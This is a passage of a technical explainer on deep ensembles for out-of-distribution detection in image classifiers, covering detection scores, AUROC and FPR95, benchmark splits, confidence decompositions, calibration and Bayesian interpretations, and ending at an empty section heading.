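# Deep ensembles for out-of-distribution detection: how averaging networks changes confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

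## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier, and what a deep ensemble is

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a trained model is in use, that an input is unlike the data the model learned from. In image classification, this usually means noticing that a picture shows none of the things the classifier can name. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that share a design and training data but start from different random weights, and whose predictions are averaged. Averaging usually lowers confidence compared with the single networks, and lowers it more on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles generally detect such inputs better than one network does, though researchers disagree about why, and the improvement varies a good deal with how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data.

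### From class scores to a detector

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for every input, one per class. These are the logits, and a larger logit means stronger evidence for its class. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, with none reserved for "none of these". The known classes therefore share all of the probability whatever the input, and the largest share is at least $1/K$. A cat-dog classifier given a photograph of an airplane will split the probability between cat and dog, and its training does not require an even split. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a network has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs. If the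 airplane happens to have some of those features, the network can label it a cat with high confidence.

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs come from a different one. To use a classifier as a detector, one computes a single number, called the score, from its output and compares it with a threshold. The detector accepts inputs on one side of the threshold as ID and flags the rest as OoD. The literature on ensembles commonly uses three scores.

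Confidence is the largest class probability, $\max_k p_k(x)$, also known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector treats low confidence as a sign that an input is OoD. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper gave out-of-distribution detection its name. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that confidence is misleading on its own, because networks can be quite confident on inputs they misclassify and on OoD inputs. Confidence can still be useful for detection because, even when it is high on OoD inputs, it may still be lower than on ID inputs.

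Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes share it equally. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.67 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. High entropy counts as a sign of an OoD input.

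Energy bypasses the probabilities and works on the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Liu and colleagues introduced it as a detection score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), where lower energy means a more ID-like input. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall size. Logits of 8, 5 and 4 give a confidence of 0.94, and so do logits of 3, 0 and −1, but the energies are −8.07 and −3.07. Using energy as a score assumes that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller logits overall. The network doesn't need retraining, because only the last step of the calculation changes.

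All of these scores detect unfamiliar inputs only indirectly. Confidence and entropy measure how unsure the network is about which known label to give, and Li and colleagues object that this differs from whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A blurred in-distribution photograph that could show a cat or a dog also gets low confidence.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector uses confidence. Four ID inputs receive 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OoD inputs receive 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50.

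AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random OoD input as more unusual than a random ID input. The four ID inputs and three OoD inputs form twelve pairs. The OoD input at 0.92 has lower confidence than two of the ID inputs, the one at 0.70 has lower confidence than three, and the one at 0.50 has lower confidence than all four. Nine of the twelve pairs are therefore ordered correctly, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

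FPR95 is the share of OoD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60. Two of the three OoD inputs lie above it, so FPR95 is 67%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest confidence. Removing the one at 0.60 halves FPR95 to 33% and raises AUROC from 75% to 89%. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a change to the model that lowers every confidence but leaves the inputs in the same order affects neither measure.

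Papers differ in which group they treat as "positive", which affects FPR95 but not AUROC. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OoD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OoD inputs. In the example, that would be 50% instead of 67%.

### New classes, and the line between near-OoD and far-OoD

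In a covariate shift, the images change but the classes stay the same. A blurry or cartoon dog is still a dog, and ideally the classifier would still recognise it. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, so none of the classifier's labels is correct and the only useful response is to flag the input. Most work on OoD detection concerns semantic shift, and "OoD input" here means an input from a new class unless otherwise stated.

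Researchers divide inputs from new classes into near-OoD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OoD inputs, which do not. Near-OoD inputs can be very hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on three classes of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distance from the training data in those features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

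In practice, a benchmark defines which inputs count as unfamiliar by listing datasets. Researchers usually use the lists from Zhang and colleagues for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and about 1.3 million training images.

| Training data | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 other classes from the same image collection), Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
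| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard (980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K), NINCO (5,879 hand-checked images) | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. If a picture of a truck were left in an OoD set, for example, a detector that correctly accepted it as familiar would be marked wrong.

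The line between near and far is a convention rather than a measured distance. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, called a dataset near if only the classes were new and far if the style or domain of the images had obviously changed as well. For CIFAR-10, the division in the 2023 version is based on image content. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that similarity of meaning gives no clear division, so Zhang and colleagues looked at how well existing detectors did on each dataset and classified the harder ones as near-OoD. Far-OoD inputs are therefore easier to detect on their ImageNet benchmark partly because of how they built it.

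Near-OoD inputs are not always harder to detect than far-OoD inputs. In the 2023 results, the confidence of a single network gave an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OoD and 90.7% on far-OoD inputs for CIFAR-10, and 76.0% and 85.2% for ImageNet-1K. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the order reversed, with 80.3% on near-OoD and 77.8% on far-OoD inputs. The gap also depends on the score used. On ImageNet-1K, energy raised the far-OoD AUROC to 89.5% but left the near-OoD AUROC almost unchanged at 75.9%. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) kept the same near-OoD sets for ImageNet but used only iNaturalist and Textures as far-OoD. Their single-network baseline scored 77.7% on near-OoD and 77.9% on far-OoD inputs.

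Such changes to the lists are common. For CIFAR-10, *Perturb and Correct* (2026) keeps the 2023 lists whole, but *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses CIFAR-100 as its only near-OoD set, and *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) drops Places365 from the far-OoD group. Far-OoD averages from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the papers name the same benchmark.

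### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of a single value for each weight. Combining models to improve accuracy was already an old practice, but they wanted to know whether it would also improve estimates of uncertainty.

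1. Choose a network design and a loss such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true class probabilities.
2. Set up $M$ networks of that design, the members, and give each its own random initial weights.
3. Train every member separately on the entire training set, with the examples in a different random order for each.
4. For a new input, run all $M$ members and average their probabilities class by class:

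$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

The averaged class probabilities still add up to one, so confidence and entropy can be computed from them as usual. Energy is computed from logits, which averaging probabilities does not produce. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) compute the energy of each member and average the results.

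Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same data. Bagging, an older method, trains each member on a random resample of the training set so that the members will differ. But a resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random initial weights and random data order were enough to make the members differ, because neural network training can end in many different solutions. The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs that have been slightly altered to raise the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged this step not strictly necessary, and Xia and Bouganis leave it out of their definition.

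Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members as a default. In their ImageNet results, classification error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten, which may explain why five remained common. These results measure accuracy, so they don't establish how many members detection needs. Recent papers use similar numbers. *Perturb and Correct* compares against a five-member ensemble, Hofman and colleagues use ten, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) uses four, citing earlier work that found diminishing returns beyond five.

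An ensemble of $M$ networks needs roughly $M$ times the training, storage and computation per prediction of a single network. Hofman and colleagues report training times on ImageNet of about 3 hours for a single model and 25 hours for ensemble methods, and on CIFAR-10 of about half an hour and 5 hours. The members do not interact, so anyone with enough hardware can train them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. *Perturb and Correct* reports about 400,500 seconds of training, or more than four and a half days, for the 50-member ensemble in its CIFAR-10 experiment.

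At large scale, researchers sometimes save effort by not training every member from scratch. In the ImageNet ensemble of Hofman and colleagues, all ten members start from the same pretrained weights and differ only because of randomness in further training. They may well be more alike than members trained from scratch, so results for one kind of ensemble may not hold for the other.

To test deep ensembles on unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on the objects in CIFAR-10, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other images. In the first two tests, the ensemble's predictions on unseen classes had higher entropy than those of Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less compute and randomly switches off parts of one network at prediction time. Among the letters, the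 ensemble's members agreed most on "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. On ImageNet, the uncertainty on unseen classes improved as the ensemble grew.

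## How averaging changes confidence, and when it widens the gap

The higher uncertainty that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured on unseen classes comes partly from the arithmetic of averaging. Take an ensemble of $M$ members and let $c$ be the class with the highest averaged probability for an input $x$. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that the members give to $c$. A member that ranks some other class first gives $c$ less than its own top probability, and averaging removes exactly that shortfall:

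$$\underbrace{\max_k \bar p_k(x)}_{\text{ensemble confidence}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}(x)}_{\text{members' average confidence}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\max_k p_k^{(m)}(x) - p_c^{(m)}(x)\Big]}_{\text{disagreement term } D(x)}$$

The disagreement term is never negative, because no member can give $c$ more than its own top probability. It is zero when all members rank the same class first, even if they give that class different probabilities. An ensemble is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, an inequality that Wu and Gales (2021) use in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) give the full equation in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* and remark that, to their knowledge, nobody in machine learning had used its last term as a measure of uncertainty before.

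The equation holds for any networks and any input, so any explanation of why ensembles are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs must be consistent with it. With $K$ classes, the ensemble's confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, so disagreement can lower it only slightly when the members are already unsure. Confidence drops sharply only when the members are individually confident but predict different classes.

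Averaging the equation over ID inputs and over OoD inputs, then subtracting, gives the effect on the confidence gap:

$$\text{ensemble's gap} = \text{members' average gap} + \big(\text{mean } D \text{ on OoD} - \text{mean } D \text{ on ID}\big)$$

Averaging therefore widens the gap exactly when the mean disagreement term is larger on OoD inputs than on ID inputs. A fall in confidence on OoD inputs is not enough, since confidence on ID inputs may fall just as much.

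### A three-member example

Suppose an ensemble of three networks sorts inputs into three classes. On a clear ID input, the members assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94 to the same class, which average 0.93. On a far-OoD input, each member assigns 0.80 to a different class and 0.10 to each of the other two, so every class averages 0.33. On a near-OoD input, the members assign 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75 to the same class, which average 0.80.

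| Input | Members' average confidence | Disagreement term | Ensemble confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Far-OoD | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Near-OoD | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The members' average gap is 0.13 for both OoD inputs. After averaging, the gap is about 0.60 for the far-OoD input and still 0.13 for the near-OoD input. The example assumes that the members agree on the near-OoD input. Whether real networks do so, and why, has to be determined empirically.

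Disagreement on ID inputs can narrow the gap. Suppose a blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog, and two members give 0.70 to cat and 0.30 to dog while the third does the reverse. The members' average confidence is 0.70 and the ensemble's is 0.57. If a quarter of the ID inputs are like this and the rest are like the clear one, mean ID confidence is 0.87 for the members and 0.84 for the ensemble. Confidence on the near-OoD input is 0.80 in both cases, so the gap narrows from 0.07 to 0.04. A dataset with many ambiguous or mislabelled images could plausibly produce this pattern.

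### The same split for entropy and squared error

Entropy splits in a similar way. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the members' average entropy plus a term for how far they differ, the mutual information (MI):

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log (p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k)$, which is zero only when the member's probabilities match the average. A third version, which Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) use in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, starts from a quadratic measure of uncertainty:

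$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(1 - \sum_k \big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2\Big) + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_k \big(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\big)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier derive all three from one formula. Each is the average over the members of a convex function $G$ of the predicted probabilities, minus $G$ of the averaged prediction. The disagreement term takes $G$ to be the largest probability, MI takes the negative entropy, and the variance takes the sum of squares. None of them can be negative, because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality).

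The choice of $G$ matters because the largest probability is a linear function as long as the same class has the highest probability, so differences between members cancel. Entropy and the sum of squares are curved everywhere, so any difference between members has an effect. Two sets of lower probabilities for the near-OoD members of the example illustrate this. In the first set, each member splits its remaining probability evenly between the other two classes. In the second, one member assigns all of its remaining 0.20 to the second class, another assigns all of its remaining 0.15 to the third, and the last splits its remainder evenly.

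| Input | Disagreement term | MI | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID, remainder split evenly | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Ambiguous ID | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Far-OoD | 0.47 | 0.460 | 0.327 |
| Near-OoD, remainder split evenly | 0 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Near-OoD, remainder split differently | 0 | 0.085 | 0.013 |

The disagreement term is zero for both near-OoD inputs, while MI grows from 0.005 for the first to 0.085 for the second. The second near-OoD input therefore has higher MI than the ambiguous ID input, but lower variance and a lower disagreement term. Because the three measures can rank the same inputs differently, results for one may not hold for another. MI's extra sensitivity doesn't guarantee better detection, because members can also differ about the lower-ranked classes on ID inputs.

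The Brier score measures prediction error as the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Abe and colleagues point out that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance, whichever label is correct, so one can compute the improvement without knowing any labels. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) applies this to 100 networks trained to predict the phase of El Niño from simulated ocean and wind data. As warming shifted the inputs away from the training period, the members disagreed more, and the ensemble's advantage over single networks grew accordingly. The classes stayed the same in that study. When an input comes from a new class, none of the available labels is correct, so the variance measures only uncertainty and not improvement.

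### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Some ensembles average the members' logits and apply the softmax once at the end. Abe and colleagues describe probability averaging as far more common, but Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, list published work of both kinds. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging log-probabilities amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, and that averaging raw logits gives the same scores up to a constant shift. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the result is:

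$$\tilde p_k(x) = \frac{\prod_m p_k^{(m)}(x)^{1/M}}{\sum_j \prod_m p_j^{(m)}(x)^{1/M}}$$

The identity above does not hold for the confidence of this prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first class 0.999 and 0.60. Averaging probabilities gives 0.80, but averaging logits gives 0.97, which is higher than the members' average confidence. If the second member instead gives 0.90 to the other class, averaging probabilities gives 0.55, while averaging logits still gives 0.91, because one very large logit can outweigh a member that favors another class. When the members favor different classes with equal strength, both methods give the same confidence, which is 0.33 in the far-OoD example.

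*HEDGE* (2026), which detects AI-generated images with five models, averages the models' logits rather than their probabilities. It argues that the softmax squeezes large differences between logits into probabilities close to 0 or 1, so averaging probabilities can hide disagreements between the models. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are almost the same, but the logits behind them differ considerably. Which method loses more information depends on whether the size of a large logit reflects real evidence. That is doubtful on unfamiliar inputs, because single networks can be very confident when they are wrong.

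The available comparisons of averaging methods mostly concern accuracy. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), the members work on different kinds of input, such as sound and video. On the CREMA-D dataset, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging probabilities did worst, but improved when each model was first adjusted to give more realistic probabilities. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combines a standard model with one built to withstand shifts in the data. How the two were combined hardly affected ID accuracy, but adjusting each model's probabilities on ID data before combining them gave the best accuracy on shifted data. Neither result shows which kind of averaging better separates known classes from new ones, and neither concerns members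 that share a design and training data.

For detection, *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) proposes skipping the final softmax and using the largest averaged logit as the score. Because the largest logit is also a convex function, a version of the identity still holds, and the score equals the members' average top logit minus a disagreement term measured in logits. Energy behaves similarly. If three members produce logits of (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), each has an energy of −4.04, but the averaged logits have an energy of −2.43, which counts as more OoD-like. "Ensemble energy" can also mean the average of the members' energies, which Xia and Bouganis use. In this example that average is −4.04, which leaves the disagreement out of the score.

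### Why each extra member adds less

Members of a deep ensemble are independent draws from the same training procedure, which makes the effect of adding more of them easy to work out for the variance. Let $V$ be the variance for some input across all the networks that the procedure could produce. An ensemble of $M$ members captures, on average,

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) V$$

Two members capture half of the possible variance, five capture 80%, ten capture 90% and twenty capture 95%. The variance equals the improvement in Brier score, so the improvement levels off at the same rate.

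Measurements fit this well. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and reported Brier scores of 0.464 for one network and 0.440 for four. From those two values, the formula predicts 0.436 for eight members and 0.434 for fifteen, and the measured scores were 0.435 and 0.432. In the El Niño study, McAfee and Barnes trained 100 networks but found that accuracy and the quality of the probabilities stopped improving at about 10 to 20. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, by Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues, identifies conditions under which a different loss, the negative log-likelihood, follows a power law in the number of members, so its improvements also shrink as members are added.

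Confidence also levels off as members are added, though not always at the same rate. Adding members can only lower the ensemble's expected confidence, because the average over a larger sample tends to be closer to the average over all possible networks. If most networks would predict the same class, a few members are enough to get close to that limit. If predictions are scattered over many classes, a small ensemble has too few members to reflect the full spread. When five members each assign probability 1 to a different ImageNet class, the ensemble's confidence is still 0.20, and with ten such members it is 0.10. Additional members should therefore lower confidence most on inputs where networks disagree widely, although a small ensemble's confidence may already be low enough to flag those inputs.

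### A wider gap need not mean better detection

AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked by confidence, while the confidence gap is the difference between mean ID and mean OoD confidence. Suppose two ID inputs have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and two OoD inputs have 0.8 and 0.6. The gap is 0.10, and AUROC is 75% because three of the four ID–OoD pairs are in the right order. If averaging lowers the OoD input at 0.6 to 0.1, the gap grows to 0.35, but AUROC stays at 75% because that input was already below both ID inputs. If averaging instead lowers the OoD input at 0.8 to 0.65, the gap grows only to 0.175, but AUROC rises to 100% because both OoD inputs are now below both ID inputs.

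The gap can narrow even when detection improves. Suppose averaging changes the ID confidences from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.75 and 0.70, and the OoD confidences from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.69 and 0.60. The mean gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, yet both ID inputs now have higher confidence than both OoD inputs. Detection depends on whether the networks disagree on the OoD inputs that single networks are too confident about.

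The gap computed from the members' average confidence equals the average of the members' own gaps, but the same is not generally true of AUROC. Averaging the members' confidences can reorder the inputs, and so change AUROC, even if the disagreement term is zero everywhere. If an ensemble has a higher AUROC than a single network, that alone is therefore not evidence that disagreement caused the improvement.

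### Lower confidence on familiar inputs

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 60% of the predictions it makes with 60% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Averaging networks usually raises accuracy on in-distribution inputs and never raises mean confidence above the members' average. This improves calibration if the members are overconfident, as neural networks often are, and worsens it if they are already calibrated.

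Wu and Gales turn this into a short proof. Suppose each member's mean confidence over a dataset equals its accuracy, and suppose the same is true of the ensemble. Then:

$$\text{ensemble accuracy} = \text{ensemble confidence} \le \text{members' average confidence} = \text{members' average accuracy}$$

If an ensemble's members are calibrated and it is more accurate than its average member, it must be underconfident. The proof of this concerns calibration over the whole dataset, which is the weakest form. Wu and Gales leave open what follows in general for stricter forms.

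The usual repair is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$p_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the prediction less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. One fits $T$ on held-out ID data. Rahaman and Thiery tested the order of the two operations on CIFAR-100, using the full training set:

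| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Ensemble of those networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Averaging improved the calibration of the overconfident networks but made that of the well-calibrated ones much worse. The disagreement term on ID inputs can also be roughly estimated from the table. The scaled networks had a mean confidence of about 71%. If all of the ensemble's 13.2% calibration error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 65%, so disagreement lowered confidence on ID inputs by about six percentage points. Averaging widens the gap only for OoD inputs on which it lowers confidence by more than that.

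The problem can grow as the ensemble gets larger. In the experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, while the Brier score kept improving. The individual networks were probably already underconfident, because Rahaman and Thiery trained them with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. But McAfee and Barnes report a similar effect without mixup. Their 100-member ensembles were still well calibrated, but had a higher ECE than almost all of their members. Temperature scaling brought the ensembles' ECE back into the members' range.

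Applying a single temperature to the averaged prediction never changes which class is most likely, but scaling the members before averaging can, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns. If one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.95 and two others give it 0.35, the average is 0.55. Scaling each member with $T = 0.5$ first lowers the average to 0.48, making the other class more likely. The effect on accuracy seems to be tiny in practice. On CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales saw accuracy change by at most 0.04 percentage points in four ensembles. Scaling reduced ECE in three of them, slightly more when applied after averaging. The fourth was already well calibrated, and its ECE hardly changed.

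However, scaling after averaging doesn't always help. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that it only sometimes improved on plain averaging, and that scaling before averaging made calibration much worse on a dataset of crack patterns. When data are scarce, a temperature fitted to a small validation set may also be a poor estimate.

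### What temperature scaling does for detection

With two classes, scaling the averaged prediction changes the confidences but keeps the inputs in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change somewhat, because the scaled confidence also depends on the lower probabilities. At $T = 0.5$, the confidence of a prediction of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 rises to 0.73, while that of a prediction of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 rises to 0.82. The temperature is fitted using only ID data, so it is not chosen to make these changes in order improve detection.

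Rahaman and Thiery present a larger entropy difference between familiar and OoD inputs as an improvement in OoD detection. They trained on CIFAR-10, used visually different classes from CIFAR-100 as OoD inputs, and measured the difference in median entropy between the two groups. It was 0.342 for single networks, 0.359 for the ensemble and 0.521 for the ensemble after temperature scaling. But a temperature below 1 can increase this difference without changing how a detector would rank the inputs. For example, two-class predictions with confidences of 0.93 and 0.60 have entropies of 0.25 and 0.67. Scaling with $T = 0.5$ changes these to 0.03 and 0.62, so the difference grows from 0.42 to 0.58 but the order stays the same. Without an AUROC, the increase to 0.521 doesn't establish better detection. Averaging alone increased the difference from 0.342 to 0.359, which is only slightly more than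 the reported variation of 0.015 between single networks.

Confidence also cannot be calibrated on inputs from new classes. Every label the classifier can give is wrong there, so its accuracy is zero, and even the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$, is too high. Temperature scaling can make an ensemble's confidence match its accuracy on familiar images, so it is useful when a user needs those probabilities. Detection then requires a new threshold, because the old one no longer accepts the same share of ID inputs.

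## The view that disagreement between networks marks an unfamiliar input

Averaging widens the confidence gap when members disagree more on OoD inputs than on ID inputs. The usual explanation of why ensembles detect OoD inputs well gives a reason to expect this greater disagreement. A network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training set, so many different networks can fit that set about equally well. These networks give similar answers on inputs like the training data, because training penalises wrong answers there. On other inputs, their answers are not constrained by training and depend on chance factors such as the initial weights. If independently trained members disagree about an input, the training data probably did not determine the answer.

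De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, express this view in terms of "consistent" hypotheses, meaning all networks of a given design whose training error is acceptably low. The uncertainty about an input is the spread of these networks' predictions for it, and an ensemble is a small sample of these networks. More training data rules out networks that make mistakes on the training distribution, but two networks can agree perfectly there and still differ elsewhere, so disagreement on out-of-distribution inputs can remain large even with unlimited training data.

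Distance from the training data limits how much networks that agree on that data can disagree elsewhere. Suppose two networks have the same output at a training input, and neither output can change by more than $k$ per unit of distance. At distance $d$ from that input, the outputs differ by at most $2kd$. This limit grows with distance, but the networks may still agree far from the data.

### Two classifiers that differ only off the data

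Suppose that all training inputs lie on a horizontal line in the plane, with one class clustered around $(3, 0)$ and the other around $(-3, 0)$. A linear classifier computes

$$g(x) = a x_1 + b x_2$$

and gives the right-hand class the probability $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Gradient descent changes $b$ in proportion to $x_2$, which is zero for every training input, so $b$ keeps its random initial value. Take two members trained until $a = 2$, one of which started with $b = 1$ and the other with $b = -1$.

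| Input | Right-hand class, member 1 | Right-hand class, member 2 | Ensemble confidence | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), in the right-hand cluster | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 |
| (0, 0), midway between the clusters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 6), far above the line | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| (9, 0), far to the right | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0 |

The two members make identical predictions everywhere on the line. Far above it, they predict different classes with confidence 0.998, and averaging lowers the confidence to 0.50. The ensemble's confidence is also 0.50 midway between the clusters, but there each member's own confidence is 0.50 and their predictions are identical, so the mutual information (MI) is zero. Far to the right, both members predict the same class with high confidence, so the ensemble's confidence is high even though the input is unlike anything in the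 training set.

The result also depends on the training method. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, would shrink $b$ in both members until they agreed everywhere, even though the data contain no information about $b$. De Mathelin and colleagues argue that weight decay and small initial weights have a similar effect on real ensembles, because they confine the members to a small part of the set of networks consistent with the data.

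### The Bayesian reading

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior distribution over the weights $w$ and updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to obtain the posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. The prediction is an average over all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Ordinary training replaces it with a single weight setting. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a deep ensemble approximates it better because its members come from different peaks of the posterior. A second weight setting that computes nearly the same function as the first adds little to the average, so a few members from different peaks can approximate the integral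 better than many samples from one peak.

Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem, where they could compute the Bayesian average almost exactly by running 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks gave uncertainty similar to that of the near-exact average. Variational inference, which here fitted a simple distribution around one peak, was extremely overconfident in those gaps, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped.

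The Bayesian average assumes that one weight setting is correct and that the posterior's spread reflects ignorance about which one. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, and Wilson and Izmailov expect an ensemble's members to converge in the same way. This is consistent with the claim that disagreement can survive unlimited data. In the two-classifier example, more inputs on the line would narrow the posterior for $a$ but leave $b$ as uncertain as it was under the prior.

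However, the members are not exact samples from the posterior. The average weights them equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, says that later work links deep ensembles to Bayesian inference more rigorously, but still describes them as lacking the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. Even an exact posterior would not guarantee high uncertainty on OoD inputs. In the example, a prior concentrated near $b = 0$ would remove nearly all the disagreement.

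### Separate random starts reach different functions

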